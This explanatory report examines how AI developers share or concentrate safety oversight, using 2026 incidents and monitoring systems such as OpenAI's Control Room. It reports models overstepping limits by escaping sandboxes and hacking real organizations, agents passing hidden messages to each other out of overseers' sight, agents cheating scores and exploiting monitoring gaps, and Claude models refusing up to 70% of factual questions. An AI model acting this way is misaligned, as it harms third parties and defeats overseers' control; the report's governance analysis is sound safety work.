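Anthropic's counterpart to the *Preparedness Framework* is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies on two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out Anthropic's safety and security goals. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains what Anthropic's models can do, what could go wrong, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. In some circumstances, outside reviewers examine a Risk Report.

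Anthropic's staff gather the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decide whether to proceed. The board of directors approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors.

The Trust can block a release only through the board. Trustees who thought a release was too dangerous would have to persuade the directors or use their power over the board's membership, which might take too long to stop the launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Still, the trustees help choose the directors and cannot profit from a launch, which partly answers the worry that a board will represent only shareholders.

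Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, which internal governance bodies review before an external launch. Since September 2025 the company has extended this approach to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council also reviews how the company applies the framework. No independent trust or nonprofit board oversees these bodies.

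| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the risks | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can reverse | Foundation's board, through its safety committee | Board of directors, most of whom the Trust can elect | Senior management at Google |

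### Why keep oversight inside?

Insiders can see more than outsiders can. OpenAI's monitoring system begins with probes that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then read its reasoning and check how it uses tools, and investigative agents can review the full record of a task to decide whether a person should step in. An outsider needs deep access to do any of this, and time to learn what normal behavior looks like in that developer's systems.

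Overseers inside the developer can also act faster. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a fault in the network's domain name system, which translates web addresses, to reach the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

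OpenAI has since built a way to stop such a run automatically. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system, called Control Room. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case and an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A monitoring system can withdraw this permission, which cuts off further output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job can get output.

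Outside oversight cannot easily match this speed. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face breached the company's systems more than 30 hours after escaping their sandbox. A partner who needed two days to convene a meeting would have been too late. But OpenAI's own staff did not stop the attack either. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. The replay shows that the new system can catch an attack its designers had already studied, but it gives less assurance about unfamiliar attacks.

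A developer can also share some of its powers without losing speed. Control Room carries out a stop instruction no matter who gives it, so a developer could let a partner send one. OpenAI would lose some control over its schedule by doing this.

Security is another reason to keep oversight inside. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and isolates them further with virtual machines and network barriers. Outside evaluators increase the risk of a leak, though a developer can reduce that risk by having them work in its offices, on its machines.

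Finally, concentrated oversight makes one person responsible. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee accepts the remaining risk, so nobody can claim to have assumed that a partner was checking. But this matters only if someone knows who made the decision and can hold them to account. OpenAI had not said who made its August decision to stop some of its training, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The board could find out, but the public cannot tell whether the safety advisers prevailed over reluctant executives or the executives acted on their own.

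### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence for concentrated oversight is that OpenAI's insiders did stop valuable work, three times in about two months.

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on models it intended to deploy. It also kept its largest planned frontier run on hold and restarted it on August 28. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many research jobs involving cybersecurity or the Astra model remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that as long as it takes to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads," according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

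The September escape led OpenAI to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's disclosures. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

During that stop, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that the company's own researchers raised the security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

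GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of the three cases because OpenAI acted before the model reached customers, whereas the two training pauses followed escapes. With Astra, concentrated oversight worked as it is supposed to. Staff found a problem in testing and told people with authority, who gave up a launch.

The timing makes OpenAI's motives harder to judge. OpenAI confirmed the delay a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, while several of them, including Altman, were calling for the industry to slow down. Under that much scrutiny, the company had more to lose than usual from another incident. The decision shows that OpenAI's leadership will act on internal warnings when outside pressure favors the same action. A better test would be whether it acts on a warning that nobody outside the company knows about, in a month when a rival is about to launch.

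OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic also voluntarily delayed its own training, for six weeks, and says that no safety incident prompted the delay.

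None of this shows how often a developer's leadership overrules a warning. A company that stopped all three of its dangerous projects could publish the same three announcements as a company that stopped three out of 30.

### Rewriting the limit

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. Version 3 of its policy dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing.

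Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In the original policy, Anthropic had also assumed that tests would show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments, were very hard for a single company to achieve. Anthropic had hoped that governments would turn voluntary limits into general rules, but the political climate had moved against regulation. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

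The argument about competitors has some force, because a pause may not make the world safer if the developer's customers move to a less careful rival. But a developer can always make this argument, since some competitor is nearly always close behind and the developer itself judges how large its lead is. A pledge that lapses under competition also fails when people most need it, because competition is the main reason to cut corners. OpenAI's pauses are slight evidence that a company can stop alone, but they lasted only days or weeks, and a pause until somebody solves a difficult research problem could last years.

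OpenAI's framework also contains an exception for competition. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also admit the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public can check whether OpenAI announces the change but can't easily check the other two conditions, because OpenAI judges them itself. The exception is more restrictive than Fortune (2025) suggested in April 2025, when it reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

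Sometimes a developer rewrites its limit too late. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework when it found that Astra might already have reached the threshold. It paused much of the work on Astra, so the old limit had some effect. However, staff were still deciding which safeguards were adequate while the company had an important product waiting.

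A developer can weaken oversight without changing its policy, by reorganizing the people who carry it out. Obsolete reported that between July 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI moved two successive heads of its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, to other work without publicly announcing the moves. In July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and OpenAI put the safety department under Glaese, who was in charge of both research and safety. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, chief research officer Mark Chen said the merger would give safety engineers a say earlier in developing models and products.

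Chen's reason is plausible, because early advice is easier to follow than a warning just before a launch. But the same executive now has to deliver research and judge whether it is safe. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Constantin sets out both accounts, but outsiders could not establish even who was doing the safety checks. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn also raised the worry that employees would become more hesitant to speak up.

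### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

Concentrated oversight failed to detect the access for roughly two months. No internal reporting line, advisory group or board committee could have helped during that time, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it. The affected government could not warn OpenAI either, since it learned of the access from OpenAI.

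OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident 10 to 40 days after discovering it, depending on when in August the discovery occurred. Some delay is reasonable while investigators establish what happened, but Australian officials could not check for damage or protect the people whose information was at risk until OpenAI chose to tell them. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company's response team investigates an incident, and the company itself then assesses whether it has a duty to report. A partner with access to the same logs and permission to contact the victim directly could have shortened the delay.

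OpenAI's detection has apparently improved. The company took about two months to discover the Medicare access, but its monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes. The comparison is encouraging but uneven, because OpenAI's monitoring covered the September training run. A breach outside that monitoring may still take months to discover, and average detection times leave out breaches that nobody has discovered.

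### What outsiders get to see

Nearly all the cases in this section became public because a developer disclosed them, so they may be quite unlike the breaches that outsiders don't know about.

Suppose developer A has 20 breaches in a year, discovers 90% of them and publishes every one it discovers, so the public sees 18. Developer B has 50 breaches, discovers 40% of them and publishes a quarter of those, so the public sees five. B looks more than three times as safe as A, although it had two and a half times as many breaches. Ranking the two by disclosed incidents would penalize A for discovering and publishing a larger share of its breaches.

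A lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how many incidents may be hidden from the public. ITPro reported that California sued the company in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested this claim yet, and the state and OpenAI may disagree about what counts as an incident. But 80 is far more than the handful that were widely known. A state can use its legal powers to obtain records that the public doesn't see.

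Researchers who compare developers more systematically face the same difficulty. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments, with the first companies signing in July 2023. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model). The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and gave each company credit for what it had publicly disclosed about meeting them.

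OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. These scores depend on what companies publish, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it published nothing specific about it, and a company could score well by describing a procedure that its staff often ignore.

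The study measures what companies disclose, not how they act, so a high score does not show whether a company's sandboxes are secure. OpenAI had the highest score in 2025 and the best-known breaches of 2026. The score was not necessarily wrong, since OpenAI may well have told the public more than its rivals did, and its openness may be one reason people know about its failures.

Christiano, who now sits on the committee that oversees OpenAI's decisions, wrote when he joined that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Developers could make this easier by publishing how many safety reviews they held, how many ended in a refusal or delay, how often leadership rejected its advisers' recommendation, and how long staff took to discover each breach. Outsiders could then compare the pauses of 2026 with the total number of reviews, which is currently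 missing. They would still need someone with access to the developer's records to confirm that the figures were complete.

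## What happens when a commercial or testing partner shares the duty?

When an AI developer shares oversight with a partner, either side may skip its part or assume that the other has done it. Both have happened at AI developers. In 2022, Microsoft gave users access to an OpenAI model without waiting for a safety review. In 2026, four developers relied on the same outside firm to run dangerous tests, and their models broke into the systems of real organizations.

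### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and supplies it with computing power. It also builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company can release a new model to the public. The Deployment Safety Board was responsible for reviewing models before release.

Accounts differ over whose board it was. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by *The New Yorker*, describes a board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up together. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes it as OpenAI's own. How many seats each company held is unclear. Depending on whether Microsoft had any, it ignored either a check it had helped to create or a supplier's internal procedure.

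In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, who did not know they were using it. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Altman may or may not have known about it by then. The researcher Jacob Hilton said that people "kind of completely ignored" the incident.

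Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first denied the story, telling *The New York Times* that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4. The company did not confirm GPT-4's involvement until *The New Yorker* published its investigation in April 2026, more than three years after the tests.

The board could judge the model and OpenAI could advise against the test, but Microsoft could still launch it, and nobody who objected could stop it. The chain calculation for split oversight included a chance that each step would fail, but Microsoft skipped a step entirely, and the people responsible for that step had no way to make the company wait.

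Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about the test in court in May 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a rival developer, xAI, claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Campbell said that the model in India did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful."

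Her view seems reasonable. The test is evidence that a partner would skip a review, not that the public was in danger. Microsoft might have waited for the review if it had thought the model was more dangerous. But it was the board's job to decide how dangerous a model was, and a company that skips reviews of models it considers safe will sometimes be wrong.

Dividing oversight between Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the failure, because either company could release the model without the other's agreement. If OpenAI had kept sole control over releases, its advice against the test would have been binding, whereas Microsoft overseeing itself would presumably have run the same test with nobody to object. If each company independently skipped the review for one model in ten, a model that only one could release would go out unreviewed 10% of the time, and a model that either could release would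 go out unreviewed 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time.

A developer can avoid this without giving up the partnership. OpenAI's Control Room already withholds output from research jobs that lack permission. A developer could likewise keep a new model out of its partners' products until the reviewers have cleared it.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The next known dispute about the board, in 2023, began inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, later testified under oath that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Asked whether that was true, she said no. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing *The New Yorker*.

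Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department. According to testimony quoted by the website Lenz, she found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing." By her account, the model then went through the board.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury a different version. He contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. If so, OpenAI broke its own limit, whereas in Murati's version someone proposed a shortcut and a colleague blocked it. Murati's version deserves more weight because she took part in the events she described, while Molo was describing what he hoped to prove.

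Murati has founded an AI company, so she is not a neutral witness, but she was not simply hostile to Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she wanted him to remain chief executive when the board removed him in November 2023, because she feared the company would fall apart. Her testimony does not establish his intentions. He might have misunderstood the legal advice, for example.

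Former directors made broader complaints. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," and said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. Helen Toner, another former director, described a pattern of poor candor, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Shivon Zilis, also a former director, said the board had been very concerned about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication." Zilis now works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The directors' testimony makes it more plausible that bad news about safety reviews would not reach the board, but it does not show what Altman knew about India or what he said about GPT-4 Turbo.

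Altman rejected the attack on his character, saying on the stand, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. That was a general defense and didn't address this model. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion," OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reports that other witnesses disputed that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. The jury rejected Musk's suit, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), but his claim was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the review.

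Musk's side also called David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert it paid $1,500 an hour. He said that if Molo's version was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out safe. A lawyer for Microsoft objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI. The objection is weak on this point, because nobody needs to understand a model to ask whether an executive told the truth about reviewing it.

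The dispute was about whether OpenAI had to send the model to the board at all. A developer with a purely internal board could have had the same argument, so splitting oversight with Microsoft did not cause it. Murati apparently saved the review by asking the lawyer herself instead of relying on Altman's word, which a busier or more trusting executive might not have done. OpenAI could depend less on luck by having its lawyers send every exemption in writing to each board member. If the board was joint, Microsoft would also have learned when OpenAI wanted to skip a review.

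### Verifying a claim of AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft have also divided responsibility for deciding whether OpenAI has built AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of experts would verify any such declaration by OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that OpenAI's restructuring that year expanded Microsoft's claim to future revenue if OpenAI achieves AGI. Either company would have been a poor judge of the question because both had money at stake.

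The panel improves on the Deployment Safety Board in one way, because it takes the judgment away from people who profit from it, but it does much less for safety. It would decide whether a model had reached a milestone, not whether anyone should release it. It could verify a milestone only after OpenAI declared one, so if OpenAI stayed quiet about a very capable model, the panel could not raise the subject itself. It is unclear how much of the arrangement remains in force.

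### An open connection at Irregular

By 2026 some partners were running tests that could do harm. Testing how well a model can hack requires asking it to hack, usually in a simulated network cut off from the internet. Irregular, a startup in Tel Aviv, runs such tests for several of the largest developers. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports that Irregular has a staff of about 45. A test lasts days or weeks, and Irregular then recommends safeguards.

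The limit in these tests was that the model should attack only fictional targets. Irregular provided the simulated network. In its instructions for the tests of Claude models, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which three Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organizations. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords or similar credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model's actions affected 15 real computers. The earliest incidents were in April.

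Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said in November that the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been set up and that Irregular fixed this the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). He presumably meant the day Irregular found out, since the connection had been open in tests since at least April.

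Someone could have prevented the incidents or discovered them sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs while they ran, or reading the transcripts and network records more carefully afterwards. Anthropic says that measures on both sides could have helped, and that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It does not say which company had agreed to do each check.

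That gap probably mattered more than any technical detail. Two companies could have noticed the connection, but each had reason to believe that the network was sealed and little reason to test that belief. The arrangement had the drawbacks of split oversight without a clear division of responsibility, since no particular person would have been at fault for failing to look.

The models in the test also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds before release, because the purpose was to measure what they could do. Anthropic says that its normal safeguards would have blocked the behavior. Without them, little besides isolation keeps a model from reaching a real target, so isolation is much more important in such a test than in ordinary use.

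The models did not reliably make up for the missing barriers. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognized that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees a possible sign of progress from older to newer models but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. A developer planning a test could not rely on the model to stop itself.

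### How the error came to light

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, Anthropic decided to look for similar incidents in its own records. It started on July 23, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents. On July 27 it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organizations. The first two it reached had not noticed anything.

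Irregular then found that other clients had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told it on July 29 that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a test, and that the site happened to share its name with a fictional target. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

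| Developer | How it learned | When it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review of transcripts | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular | July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular | Late July | First week of August |
| Google | Notice from Irregular | Late July | September 18 |

The connection led to break-ins for roughly three months before anyone noticed, but Anthropic found them in about a day once it looked. The company had the evidence all along but did not read it closely enough, so more access for either side would not have helped unless someone had used it.

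If Anthropic had built the network itself, there would have been no misunderstanding with a partner, and the error might not have happened. But a developer's own engineers can make mistakes too, as when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from an internal test that involved no partner. The delay in finding the error is harder to attribute to the partnership, since Anthropic held the transcripts. The fairest conclusion is that sharing the duty made the error more likely, but that it lasted for months because of weak monitoring, which could easily have happened under a single overseer too.

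Constantin argues that the incidents reveal a problem with managing suppliers rather than with what models can do, because they came from one faulty test network and not from four developers each losing control of a model. This usefully corrects the early coverage but goes a little too far. Lahav himself told the Indian Express that the models had made Irregular's error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Some specialists quoted by StartupCafe thought people had exaggerated the incidents, because the models were doing what the testers had asked. Even so, if the real internet was not part of the test, someone should have been watching the outgoing traffic and ended the experiment.

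When developers share a supplier, failures are less frequent, but each one affects more developers. Suppose every testing firm has a 5% chance of making an error that causes a breach in a given year. If four developers use four different firms, there is about a 19% chance that at least one developer has a breach, but almost no chance that all four do. If they all use the same firm, the chance of a breach falls to 5%, but it would affect all four. The average number of affected developers is 0.2 a year either way.

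A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI, Meta and Google had not found this error themselves, and with separate suppliers each might have had to find its own.

### Who told the public

Irregular was the first to know that a single fault connected several developers, but it left the developers to announce their own incidents, which they did over seven weeks.

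On August 7, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company had declined to say whether the fault had affected clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing. Irregular has since said it told the relevant developers in late July, so it seems to have known about Google's case when the reporter asked, six weeks before the public learned of it.

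Irregular published its own review later in August. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company chose the timing so that it and some of the other parties could complete their disclosures. Security experts were not satisfied. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, the review added nothing to what the developers had already disclosed and did not give the total number of incidents.

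A testing firm has good reasons for discretion. It handles its clients' unreleased models, and the victims of a breach deserve to hear about it before it is made public. But its clients also pay it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will keep working with Irregular. A firm in that position has little to gain by announcing a client's breach before the client does.

Anyone trying to judge how serious the problem was from the news in early August would have known of three affected developers and had no way to learn of the fourth. Contracts could help by allowing a testing firm to publish, within a fixed time, what a fault was and how many clients it affected, without naming them. Clients might resist even this, because there are so few large developers that people would still guess the names.

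### The British institute's July tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government partner that evaluates advanced models, also had trouble while Anthropic was tracing its incidents. On July 25, the institute began a set of cyber tests in which models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of hidden information.

This time the internet connection was deliberate because, according to OpenAI, the institute wanted the models to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that normally stop OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks. The instructions named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but they did not explain what the models were allowed to do on the open internet.

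UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors," so the count could overstate the scale of the problem. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's technical report as saying that the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, did no real harm.

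On July 28 the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. They later worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what the models had left there and to notify the users the models had contacted.

The institute discovered its problem in three days, whereas Anthropic and Irregular took about three months. One likely reason is that the institute both ran and monitored the tests, so nobody could assume that monitoring was someone else's job. But the institute also knew that its models were online, which gave it good reason to watch the traffic, while Anthropic and Irregular thought that theirs were offline. The comparison is better evidence for monitoring every test, including supposedly isolated ones, than for giving all the work to one organization.

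A single organization chose to open the connection, wrote incomplete rules for using it and then had to contain the results, so dividing the work did not cause the failure itself. A developer that made the same choices in its own tests would probably have had the same trouble.

The division did slow the warning, however. The institute told OpenAI on August 3, six days after detecting the activity. During that time OpenAI could not check whether the same model was behaving similarly in other partners' tests. The institute needed time to work out what had happened, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to tell Irregular about its own discovery, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

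### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations, including those with outside partners, on the day it found the suspicious transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the company also temporarily halted some training, strengthened its security and made organizational changes. Anthropic planned to monitor test transcripts continuously and to examine its suppliers more rigorously. It was discussing an independent review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

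The halt shows that a developer can act quickly against a partner's faulty test. But Anthropic says that outside partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone, along with an independent view of its models. While those tests are suspended, the developer has less evidence about what its next model can do, so a long halt could make a release less safe unless the developer also delays it.

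Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards and began writing guidance on how to run such tests safely. OpenAI announced a review of how it works with testing partners. The review would cover how the company identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and decides who monitors a test and when to stop it. It would also set clearer procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI was still working on these basic terms for sharing a dangerous task after its partners had been running such tests for some time.

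Outside experts want partners to keep testing, but under better conditions. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI's hacking abilities, told the Indian Express that developers need firms like Irregular, but that the testers need better safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, compared current practice to Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands.

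The simplest improvement would be to have one organization do each task and the other verify it. Irregular could isolate the network, and Anthropic could then try to reach the internet from inside it before starting the test. If Irregular left a connection open in 5% of its tests and Anthropic's check caught 80% of those errors, only 1% of tests would begin with an open connection. Anthropic would have to run the check even when Irregular was sure the network was sealed, because both companies were sure of that in April.

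StartupCafe reports that Republicans and Democrats in Congress have introduced a different remedy, an AI Kill Switch Act that would require developers to keep the ability to stop, limit or suspend their models. That would help during a breach that someone has noticed. Anthropic could already stop its tests and did so within hours of finding the first suspicious transcripts, but it had been unaware of the problem for the previous three months.

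## What do outside evaluators find that internal teams miss?

A partner can repeat a developer's checks rather than take over part of them, as Irregular did. In the first attempts, the team that became METR tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release in 2023. Some people concluded that it had audited the models, but METR later said that it had not. It called the work an informal pilot of what an audit might involve and said that it did not provide meaningful oversight.

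METR described several limits on its evaluation of GPT-4. Confidentiality agreements left it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect the decision to release. OpenAI provided several early versions of the model, but METR could not train them further to see what else they could do. It also never tested the released version, which had improved in some relevant ways, so it could not have known whether a danger it found in an earlier version remained at release.

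### Testing a finished model

The simplest way to repeat a developer's tests is to prompt the model through an interface and study its answers. An evaluator can learn a lot about what the model knows and how it behaves this way, but not whether the sandbox is secure or whether anyone reads the developer's monitoring alerts.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's released models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models refused much less often but gave more wrong answers.

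A rival developer's tests are useful partly because the rival worries about different faults. A team that mainly fears wrong answers may be satisfied with a model that often declines to answer, while a rival will notice that the model isn't much help.

OpenAI said GPT-5, which it released that month, was better at resisting misuse. But the company had developed GPT-5 before the results came out, so the improvement is weak evidence that the exercise changed anything. The exercise also could not have delayed a release, because the models it covered were already available.

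### Reading the developer's argument

Evaluators see more when a developer shows them why it thinks a model is safe. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including one on sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people it works for. METR (2025) judged the redactions in that report's public version justified on balance. Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions during the process, so the reviewers had some influence before the public saw either.

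A later review was less favorable. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), which had also seen non-public material, concluded in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

METR found that Anthropic had published a weak argument, but did not show that the risk was high. An internal team can easily miss a weak argument because people who already believe a conclusion tend to fill in the missing steps themselves.

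Document reviews can also be shallow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report from August and described their work as relatively lightweight. If Anthropic's staff had mistakenly left out an incident, these reviewers would probably not have discovered it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing.

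METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and included non-public evidence approved by the companies. According to SuanNi's summary of the 320-page report in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR found that AI agents could secretly start limited unauthorized operations, often cheated to raise their scores and exploited gaps in monitoring, though a thorough investigation would still expose them.

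No internal team could have made this comparison, because none sees its rivals' records. A weakness that appears at several companies is also less likely to be one team's mistake. However, because the report needed the companies' approval, it is better evidence that the weaknesses it describes exist than that there are no others.

METR's work inside Anthropic in March 2026 had likewise exposed weaknesses in internal monitoring that the company had not known about.

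### Two investigations of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI and a team of outsiders investigated the same events.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. From July 8, they used it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials online, and the next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

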